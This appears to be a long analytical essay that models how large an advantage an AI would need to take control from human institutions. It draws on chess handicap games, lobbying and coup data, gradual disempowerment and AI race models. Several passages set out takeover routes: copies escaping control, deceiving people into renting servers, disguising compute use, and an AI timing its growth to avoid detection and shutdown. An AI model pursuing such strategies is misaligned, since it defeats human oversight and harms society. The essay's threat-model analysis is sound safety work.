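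The Leela results roughly agree for strong players. If Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish 14, its break-even rating of 2600 makes a knight worth about 950 points to a strong grandmaster. The results fit less well for weaker players. A rook should have been worth more to the titled players in Jerusalem than to the others, so Leela's performance rating should have been lower against them. Instead, it was 2417 against titled players, and the remaining games imply about 2200. The groups had only 17 and 14 games, so chance could explain the gap, and many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela is configured to play every opponent as if they were good enough to break even, so it allows early draws that weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

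titotal's results look like a bigger exception. A rook worth 1,770 points to a player rated 1100 is far out of line with Kaufman's table, in which a knight is worth 300 points to the same player. The likeliest reason is the attacker. Kaufman's strong players set problems for their students, while Stockfish played as if titotal would solve every one. Leela's progress supports this. By December 2025, according to the Jerusalem report, a person needed to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen.

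The accuracy scores from Jerusalem show how much skill it takes to win with an extra rook. Lichess calculates these scores by comparing each player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody who scored below 97% beat Leela at rook handicap, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually, until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

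titotal's more general claim, that a large enough handicap defeats any amount of skill, still holds in chess. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a person who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela, after several failures, when it started without its bishops and knights. Better engines have moved the point at which the handicap becomes decisive, and nobody knows how much further it can move. Leela learned from an average of many human players, and could in principle study each opponent's past games for likely mistakes.

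### How chess differs from other conflicts

Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, but most of their opponents chose to play and could stop at any time. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that this makes Leela look stronger than it is. People often stop or choose a smaller handicap once they start winning, but stay interested while they keep losing. Many also play as fast as Leela and play worse than usual. In one category, a single user played over a thousand games and distorted the results for a rating band. The Jerusalem tournament avoids much of this bias because it had prizes and an organised field, but it has only 31 games at rook handicap.

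Repeated play also lets the defender learn. With an extra rook, titotal needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish once, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day. A defender who must not lose even once doesn't get this practice.

The rules of chess limit what skill can achieve. Both players see the whole board, so the attacker can't prepare an attack in secret, and the defender always knows who the opponent is. The players take turns, so thinking faster doesn't give a player extra moves. Neither player can take over the other's pieces, and the only way to gain a new piece is to promote a pawn. But the rules also restrict the defender. A human with an extra rook can't call for help, add defences during the game or stop the game to repair a mistake.

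## Human institutions and infrastructure as defences

An AI that tried to take control of a society would face governments, armies, courts, companies and physical infrastructure. These obstacles correspond roughly to the three kinds of defender's advantage in the models.

Legal authority works like a defence weight, because a minister or judge can issue an order with little effort and thousands of people may act on it. Each unit of effort then has more effect than a rival's. Food reserves, standing armies and power stations work like a head start, because they contribute to the defence even if nobody adds to them. Separate branches of government, different countries and backup systems are fronts, provided the attacker must defeat them all.

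| Feature | Place in the model | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and incumbency | Defence weight (b) | People stop obeying, or the attacker gains office |
| Existing stocks, forces and plant | Head start (h) | The attacker's resources outgrow them, or the attacker takes them over |
| Separate branches, countries and backups | Fronts | They share a weakness, or the attacker needs only a few of them |

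Human institutions correspond only loosely to the defender's advantage in these models. For example, an army can change sides, unlike a chess piece. It is also easy to count the same protection more than once, because an army is a stock of weapons and trained people, a body that an attacker may have to defeat, and a group that obeys its legal commander.

### Veto players and the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Someone who wants a new law must satisfy every veto player, which makes legislation an all-fronts contest.

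Suppose policy runs along a scale from 0 to 10, the current policy is 5, and each veto player accepts only changes that bring policy closer to its own ideal. A player whose ideal is 7 accepts anything between 5 and 9. A player at 8 accepts anything above 5, so adding it blocks nothing the first player would have allowed. Tsebelis calls this "absorption". A player at 4 accepts only policies between 3 and 5, so adding it blocks every change. The number of institutions therefore matters less than how far apart their ideals are. Three branches of government that took their advice from the same AI system might offer little more protection than one.

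In a 1999 study of fifteen West European countries, Tsebelis found that governments whose coalition parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws on working conditions. That supports the theory for ordinary legislation, where everyone accepts that a veto is binding.

The best data on how often the status quo survives come from lobbying in Washington. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen issues for four years. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side". The last two rows of the table give the defence weight that would produce these results if the two sides were equally capable and made equal efforts.

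| | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Issues with no change | 68 | 58 |
| Issues with modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Issues with significant change | 17 | 27 |
| Implied b if any change is a win for the challengers | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Implied b if only significant change is a win | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The implied weight falls with time because challengers keep trying. On about two thirds of the issues, the lobbyists had already been campaigning at least two years before the study began. The weight is also only one possible explanation for the results. Three independent veto players who each approved about two thirds of proposals would produce the same two-year results without it. Many proposals also failed because nobody in government paid attention to them.

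Money made little difference. The side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and colleagues say this is mainly because a strong push for change provokes equally strong opposition. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Where the challengers were much richer, policy changed on 5 of 12 issues, about the same share as in the whole sample.

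Support from inside the government mattered far more than resources. When the president's administration stayed out of a dispute or defended existing policy, the status quo had an 88% chance of surviving two years. When the administration pushed for change, that chance fell to 29%, an 18-fold drop in the odds. Moving challengers from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised their chance of success only from 17% to 32%, a 2.3-fold increase in the odds. The estimate for the administration is based on only twelve issues, and presidents may choose fights they expect to win.

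An AI's resources could matter more than the lobbies' resources did in this study. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects wealthy groups' earlier victories, so the study understates what money has achieved over the long run. Also, no lobby in the sample had a hundred times its opponents' capability or could act faster than they could organise.

The bias also protects whatever is already in place. A company that needs a new law before it can hand decisions to an AI must get past the veto players, but if no new law is needed, the company's opponents must change the status quo.

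### What coups suggest about insiders

A coup is an attempt by people inside the state to remove its leader illegally. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite. About half of these (227) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days.

Plotters usually begin with only part of the armed forces, so a 50% success rate is hard to explain if everyone else fights for the government. Suppose the plotters command a tenth of the army and r = 1. If the rest of the army resists, the plotters win 10% of the time. If half of the remaining troops stay in their barracks, the plotters' chance rises to 18%. If that half joins the coup instead, the chance rises to 55%. Defections help the plotters more because each unit that changes sides strengthens the attack as well as weakening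 the defence.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why defections tend to happen together. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they try to join the side they expect others to join. Singh also finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which fits the idea that position inside an institution matters more than numbers.

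Plotters, like other attackers, choose their moment, so the 50% figure does not measure the state's defence weight. Most coups also replace one set of rulers with another that the army, the civil service and foreign governments can accept. Soldiers might be much less willing to stand aside for an AI.

Still, the coup data and the lobbying data both indicate that institutions resist outsiders much better than they resist people who already hold positions in them. An AI system that schedules an agency's work, drafts its documents or manages its computers starts out inside the agency. Whether it could use that position depends on how much authority people have given it and how closely they monitor it.

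### Extinction and control are different aims

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team set aside whether an AI would want to cause extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it.

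They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and counted the AI as successful only if the whole species died. The main obstacle was the size and dispersal of the human population. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI controlled every warhead. It considered a pandemic a plausible threat, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach each one. Ordinary climate change would leave places to live, though a much more extreme change to the atmosphere might not. Killing everyone by any of these means would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

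In contest-model terms, extinction is close to an all-fronts aim, one that requires the attacker to win everywhere. Suppose a thousand communities could each rebuild the species, and each has only a 1% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is about 1 in 23,000. This protection comes almost entirely from independence. The extreme climate scenario is different because every community shares the same atmosphere, so their fates are not independent.

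Vermeer's team also found that the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of the four requirements. If it had an independent 50% chance of meeting each, it would have about a 6% chance of meeting all four. But the requirements are probably not independent. An AI that was very good at persuasion might persuade people to give it control of physical systems, and one that ran factories and power plants without human help would already have much of what it needed to operate alone.

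The study's method also has a limit. Three people looked for ways three known dangers could cause extinction, and they found the task very hard for any planner they could imagine. This is stronger evidence about physical obstacles, such as distance and the number of people, than about what much more capable planners could do, because those obstacles do not depend on who does the planning.

Seizing power can require much less. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million people, surrendered after five days of fighting. German bombers had killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities. The government had fled to London and continued the war from exile, but the Dutch commander-in-chief's surrender ended the fighting in most of the country, so the invaders did not have to defeat every town. An attacker who wants control needs to win on enough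 fronts to make the remaining defenders give up, and that number depends on what those defenders believe about their chances.

The obstacles that the RAND team identified also depend on people being free to isolate themselves, share information and resist. An AI that had already taken control could remove some of those obstacles over years. The difficulty of causing extinction directly is therefore weak evidence about the risk that people first lose control to an AI.

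### Fronts that share a foundation

A hospital, a bank and a water company may depend on the same software and the same electricity grid, so they may not be three separate fronts. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of computers running Windows, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and broadcasters in many countries on the same day. In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds.

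Neither the Spanish blackout nor the CrowdStrike outage involved an attacker, and people repaired most of the damage quickly. Spain had restored nearly all of its electricity supply by the next morning, and CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected machines were back online within a week. A shared weakness can bring down many fronts at once, but to win the contest an attacker would also have to keep them down while people worked to restore them.

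More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories also expected AI to help defenders fix old weaknesses. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they know the problem but also have a commercial interest in the warning.

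Cryptography is an even more widely shared foundation. Banks, governments and software companies use a few mathematical techniques to keep data secret and to prove who sent a message. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the techniques have. The two companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods.

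A flaw of this kind, unlike a bug in one company's product, can affect organisations with no common supplier, because they can still depend on the same mathematics. Counting their security teams as separate fronts would therefore overstate the protection.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. It relies on different mathematical principles and does not share the weakness. The two companies say their findings do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, and they have brought their own switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Organisations that take months to install an ordinary patch will probably need much longer to switch.

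Post-quantum cryptography is also open to question. In July, Anthropic reported that its researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards days before the joint statement, and independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

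These findings reveal a common dependency, but they also show that defenders found the problem and began replacing the method before any known attack. Public confidence is another common dependency. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of conflicting warnings in which cryptocurrencies plunged, although nobody had broken into anything. Officials and companies then coordinated their statements to calm the public.

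### Defences that change hands

When a defender adds a tool, an attacker has something else to take over. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, partly through sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element of the attack, since the other steps did not need AI.

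In a contest success function, taking over a defender's asset both weakens the defender and strengthens the attacker, as a defection does in a coup. If the defender's effort is 4 and the attacker's is 1, the attacker wins 20% of the time at r = 1. Moving one unit from the defender to the attacker raises that to 40%, while destroying the unit would raise it only to 25%. A powerful AI tool with wide access may be worth many units, so defenders must weigh the gain from using it against the harm it could do if an attacker took control of it.

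The Binance theft is a single case, and a thief needs only one way in, so it is better evidence about contests on a single front than about the takeover of a whole society. A system can also do harm without an outsider taking it over. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

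### Giving up control without a contest

The arguments so far assume that institutions would resist a loss of human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Governments and companies would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and each replacement would weaken human influence a little.

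Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because institutions need people. Wages equal about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies depend on people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs a security force, whose members could refuse an order or stage a coup.

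AI could remove a state's dependence on its citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil income, which tend to be less responsive to their people. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, protests would be easier to suppress, and nobody could refuse an order to suppress them. The possibility of a coup or mutiny makes a state vulnerable to insiders, but it is also one of the checks on the state's rulers.

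Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions runs in both directions, so separate institutions may not reliably check each other. A state could tax AI companies, or voters could demand limits on automation, but companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and those laws then help them grow. Competition also gives separate institutions a common incentive to give up human control, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not.

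Contest models do not cover a process without an opponent, but they show how such a process could make it easier for an attacker to win. Suppose human institutions make nine times the effort of a potential attacker, which gives the attacker a 10% chance of winning at r = 1. If automation reduces the human effort to the attacker's level, that chance rises to 50%, even though the attacker is no more capable.

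*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes where this process would lead. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and computers, so the income from AI would go to them or to governments that tax it. These owners would also decide what culture AI produced, because they would pay for it. The likely result, on this view, is extreme inequality of power among people. Everyone would lose control only if the AI systems were also misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their owners did not share.

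The essay also argues that a handful of governments and companies would control the most powerful systems, and that their leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. It adds that a gradual process would give people time to notice and respond. The essay's guess is that all humans being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

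The argument about ownership is persuasive only if ownership can be enforced. Property rights depend on courts and police, and in the scenario AI systems increasingly do that work. Owners are safe if those systems are reliably aligned, but if they are slightly misaligned, a legal title may be worth less than it seems. Cooperation is also uncertain, because better advisers might help rivals reach agreements more easily or exploit them more effectively. The dispute matters less to most citizens than it first appears, because they lose their influence in both accounts.

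Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which humans lose control to AI leave out conflict. They include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it, and societies in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI well before it can replace them, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI may itself cause upheaval.

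The lobbying study partly supports this objection, since attempts to change policy usually met opponents with similar resources. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect the people who resist to lose ground to those who adopt AI. Which side is right may depend on timing. While people still run the tax office, the courts and the police, opponents of automation are defending the status quo. Once AI systems run them, the same opponents must ask for a change, and in Washington the side asking for a change got nothing on 58 of 98 issues after four years.

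## How large an advantage an AI would need

The formulas for effort, weights and fronts combine into one. When both sides' efforts are fixed, the capability multiplier an attacker needs is

k = (D/A) × (b × q/(1 − q))^(1/r)

Here A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts on each front, and q is the probability with which the attacker must win each front. With n independent fronts, q is 0.5^(1/n) for an even chance of winning all of them and 1 − 0.5^(1/n) for an even chance of winning at least one.

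### A worked example

The table gives the k needed for an even overall chance when b = 3. In the middle row, the ten fronts share so many weaknesses that they protect the defender no better than three independent ones.

| What the attacker must win | Equal effort, r = 1 | Equal effort, r = 2 | Defender's effort 1,000 times greater, r = 1 | Defender's effort 1,000 times greater, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
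| One of ten fronts | 0.22 | 0.46 | 215 | 464 |
| Ten fronts that behave like three | 11.5 | 3.4 | 11,500 | 3,400 |
| All ten fronts | 41.8 | 6.5 | 41,800 | 6,500 |

The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real AI. Nobody has measured b or r for a conflict between an AI and a society, and the number of independent fronts is a guess. The table is useful mainly for comparing the assumptions.

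The resource ratio, D/A, changes the answer most. Raising it from 1 to 1,000 multiplies every figure by 1,000. Requiring the attacker to win all ten fronts instead of one multiplies k by 194 at r = 1 and by 14 at r = 2. Raising r from 1 to 2 divides the figures in the bottom row by 6.5 but increases those in the top row, because an attacker who needs only a 7% chance on each front benefits from luck.

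The ranges in the table affect this ranking, and the range for r is narrow. The battle data often gave values of r below 1, and at r = 0.5 the figure for all ten fronts with equal effort would be about 1,750. But the required k is proportional to D/A for any r, while the effect of b shrinks as r rises.

The multiplier k cannot be calculated from IQ or benchmark scores. An IQ score ranks a person against a population, so someone who scores 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 100. A model that answers twice as many test questions as its rival may achieve the same in a real conflict, or a thousand times as much. An AI's multiplier also varies with the task, and could be in the thousands for finding software flaws but below 1 for repairing a power line.

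Only the product of k and A matters, so a thousand copies of an AI that each match one person count the same as one copy with k = 1,000.

### When the defenders have AI too

If AI makes each unit of the defenders' effort m times as effective, mD replaces D in the formula and the required k rises by a factor of m, so k and m affect the outcome only through the ratio k/m. Suppose that r = 1, b = 3, both sides make equal efforts and the attacker has k = 1,000. Against people without AI, the attacker wins on all ten fronts 97% of the time. If the defenders' AI gives them m = 100, the ratio falls to 10 and the attacker wins on all ten only 7% of the time.

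If AI protects only five of the ten fronts, the same attacker has a 27% chance of winning on all ten, so protecting half the fronts still provides most of the benefit of protecting them all. An attacker who needs only one front can choose an unprotected one and win 99.7% of the time. Slow adopters, such as organisations that take months to install patches, are therefore most dangerous to everyone else where a single breach is enough.

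The calculation also assumes that the defenders' AI stays on their side, although they may have to rely on systems similar to the one attacking them.

### Who gets access first

A ratio of multipliers describes one moment, but the two sides may not get equally good AI at the same time. In Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race between two states, the odds that the leader wins are exp(Δ/σ), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing instead of pausing for safety helps a state as much as an extra lead of 0.15. If the two start level and one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time when σ = 0.1 and 68% when σ = 0.2.

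The more careful developer may therefore get the technology second. In the model, the racing state has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If it does, the AI itself gets first access to the technology.

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens next if two AIs that seek power emerge one after the other. Their model has three durations: the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack, the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and the lag between their arrivals. The attack succeeds if

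attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. With a lag of 15 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and holds. With a lag of 60 days, the attack comes before the second AI exists. The model favours attack because the defender must make up for the lag as well as match the attacker's speed. The time each AI takes to develop cancels out of the inequality if it is the same for both.

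This is a contest success function with no luck and with time in place of effort. It gives probabilities when the durations are uncertain. For example, if the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the attack succeeds about 0.3% of the time.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If a failed attack would still leave it with 45, it attacks if that chance is above about 9%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making a failed attack worse for the AI. They also think an AI would be more cautious if it did not know whether it was the first such AI, because a stronger rival might already be preparing to attack it. More rivals would also discourage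 an attack, since the attacker would have to divide its resources and win an all-fronts contest.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model fits a conflict between AI and humanity. People have no obvious equivalent of an arrival date, and disempowering them would probably resemble a conventional war more than a single cyberattack. They suggest using ordinary contest success functions instead. The timing condition still matters to people who depend on AI for their defence. A government that receives a comparable system 60 days after the attacker, and needs a year to put it to use, is safe only if the attack takes more than 425 days to prepare.

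### Arguments that the advantage is within reach

Software is easy to copy, and running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Suppose the computers that trained a human-level AI could then run 100 million copies of it, while a billion people worked full time on the defence, so that D/A was 10. With b = 3 and r = 1, each copy would have to be 418 times as effective as a person for an even chance of winning all ten fronts, and about twice as effective for an even chance of winning one. A single copy would have to be 42 billion times as effective for an even chance of winning all ten. If the copies earned enough money to increase their number to 42 billion, they would have that chance without any advantage in capability.

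This argument requires many copies of an AI working towards the same end, but the AI need not be superhuman. The argument is weakest on hardware, because the copies run in data centres that people own and can switch off, and most copies would be busy with work their owners could check. Proponents reply that AIs could pay or deceive people into renting servers for them, or could make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. The effort A would then include only the copies that escape control, which may be a small fraction of the total.

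AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, bases its argument on the quality of an AI's decisions instead of the number of its copies. It argues that people would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the two sides were equal in number, because people are more intelligent. It also says a chess player can be confident of losing to former world champion Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. Similarly, a superhuman AI could find a winning plan that nobody had thought of, provided the range of possible strategies is large. The site's examples include building wealth, persuading people, hacking, and designing weapons, with many of these happening at once.

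The comparison with Carlsen shows which side has the advantage in an even game, but not how large a handicap that advantage can overcome. In handicap chess, an amateur given enough extra material beat an engine far stronger than Carlsen, although later engines needed much less material to win. AISafety.info could fairly reply that a real attacker, unlike a chess player, can look for ways around the handicap. That is a reason to expect a higher k outside chess, but it doesn't establish whether k would be 10 or 10,000.

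The chimpanzee comparison has another difficulty. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that humanity's power comes less from individual intelligence than from the ability to pass on knowledge. Newton was not necessarily more intelligent than Archimedes, but he had many more predecessors to learn from. On this view, an AI would face a civilisation's accumulated knowledge, not just individual minds. But AI systems also learn from that knowledge, and one copy of a system could pass on a discovery to millions of others almost immediately.

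### Arguments that capability brings less power than it seems

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but they doubt that it would have a similar advantage in planning years ahead, because the world is chaotic. Better analysis improves a forecast only up to a certain horizon, beyond which even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

They distinguish short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, while long-term AI pursues its own strategy. They think the real contest would be between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. They compare it to competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

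Suppose a side's effectiveness is the geometric mean of its skill at technical work and at long-term planning. An AI that is 100 times as good as people at technical work and twice as good at planning has a multiplier of about 14. If people use equally good AI for the technical work, only the difference in planning remains, and the multiplier falls to 1.4. That is far below the 41.8 the attacker needs for an even chance of winning all ten fronts with equal effort.

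Barak and Edelman's evidence about planning is indirect. Swedish men who ran firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the army's entrance tests. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with long horizons depend less on the kind of intelligence that tests measure. This is good evidence that firms do not choose leaders by test scores, but weak evidence about a planner far outside the human range, since all the men in the sample were within it.

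An attacker may also be able to win without long-range foresight. It could take one small step, see what happened and plan again, and an AI that did this faster than its opponents would benefit from its speed even in a chaotic world. The distinction between the two kinds of AI has also become less clear since Barak and Edelman wrote, because companies now give AI agents long tasks in which the agents make many decisions themselves. If such agents form part of the defence, people have to trust them with more than isolated pieces of work.

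The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the central disagreement as whether greater capability leads to greater power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system becomes more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether it does.

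An AI may be extremely capable and still have little money, few computers and no authority to act. In contest models, such an AI has a high k (capability) but a low A (the attacker's resources). Cutting A to a thousandth of its previous level offsets a thousandfold increase in k. Whether the required advantage is "very large" is therefore partly a policy choice, since people can keep D/A, the ratio of the defender's resources to the attacker's, high by limiting the resources they give the AI.

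Whether they will do so is uncertain. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* notes that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China encourage faster adoption. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, competition could also lead people to give up control without a fight. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It concludes that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. In the formula, that means keeping m close to k, which requires giving defenders powerful AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's approach requires limiting what any AI can do by itself. A society could try both, but every permission it gives a defensive system increases the resources that system would have if it turned against its owners.

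### Growing before attacking

An attacker too weak to win today may be able to grow stronger. Economists' models of competition between countries offer some guidance on whether an early lead in AI would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, models a leading and a following economy in which AI can do any job a person can. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality, AI adoption and computing hardware.

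Each gap can widen the others. Better AI spreads through the economy faster, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, knowledge leaks to the follower, and its companies copy the leader's. Sytsma shows that when hardware is plentiful and no gap feeds itself, the lead keeps growing if

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (rate at which the quality gap closes) × (rate at which the usage gap closes)

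If each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two effects of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the follower catches up. If both effects are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls further ahead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions. In about a fifth of them, the forces that close the gap were stronger than those that widen it. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it every year. A longer initial lead made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

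The proportion of extreme outcomes depends heavily on Sytsma's assumptions, so it is not a forecast. In about five eighths of the simulations, Sytsma assumed that a lead in AI quality directly speeds up further improvement, as it would if AI did the research. These simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only about 5% of the other simulations reached a 100-fold gap.

How much a late response can achieve also depends on whether research is assumed to be self-reinforcing. Sytsma let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures, including controls on advanced chips, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.

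Sytsma models a world in which people keep control of their AI, and does not claim that a richer economy could force a poorer one to obey. But a contest success function can show how such a gap in resources might affect any conflict that followed. Suppose each side spends the same share of its income, both are equally capable, b = 3 and r = 1. An attacker with five times the defender's income wins on all ten fronts 1% of the time, and one with 100 times the income does so 74% of the time. The period when the follower could still change the outcome would therefore look fairly safe in military terms.

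An AI acting against its owners' wishes would start with far fewer resources than a national economy, and would have to grow without being noticed. Suppose k = 1, and the AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources and must win on all ten fronts. Its resources would have to double between 15 and 16 times to give it an even chance of winning. If the defenders have a 10% chance of finding it and shutting it down during each doubling, its best plan is to wait for 18 doublings, which succeeds 13% of the time. If that chance is 1%, its best plan is to wait for 21 doublings, which succeeds 80% of the time.

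Good monitoring can thus protect a society whose other defences would eventually fail. This example assumes that the defenders' resources stay the same. If they double as quickly as the attacker's, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and only increases its risk of discovery.

Offering an attacker a share of the future may not persuade it to stop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if the leader's chance of winning rises over time, any concession makes the leader stronger and leaves it with at least as much reason to attack later. They acknowledge that large gains from trade could change this. For example, an AI that depended on human factories would lose by destroying the economy that ran them, though this protection would weaken as the AI learned to run the factories itself.

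### Winning over the defenders

An attacker can also gain resources by persuading other people to fight for it. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses three conquests of the early 1500s to dispute the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' equipment that they could take on a force ten times their size, but estimates that they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size.

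Their weapons were better than their opponents' but far from overwhelming. Their guns were slow to reload, and many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo sees conquest as a largely diplomatic process, in which each victory attracts allies who help win the next.

The allies are also the main reason to doubt that these cases were victories by a tiny force. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%, or 49 local fighters for every Spaniard. Many came from peoples who were already enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to join. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 therefore greatly exaggerates the odds the army faced, and a much smaller k can explain its victory.

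Another objection is that smallpox and other infections from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas and threw both empires into disorder. Even if disease had removed 90% of an empire's strength, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would still have been 1,000 to 1, but losses on that scale can destroy a chain of command and leave the survivors much weaker than an intact force of the same size. Disease does not explain the Portuguese victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections.

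The three cases were also chosen from among the successes. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as those of Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. Together, these objections make the conquests weak evidence that a small advantage in capability is usually enough. The conquests are better evidence that a small group can gain control of a large society if it finds a divided population and takes charge of one side.

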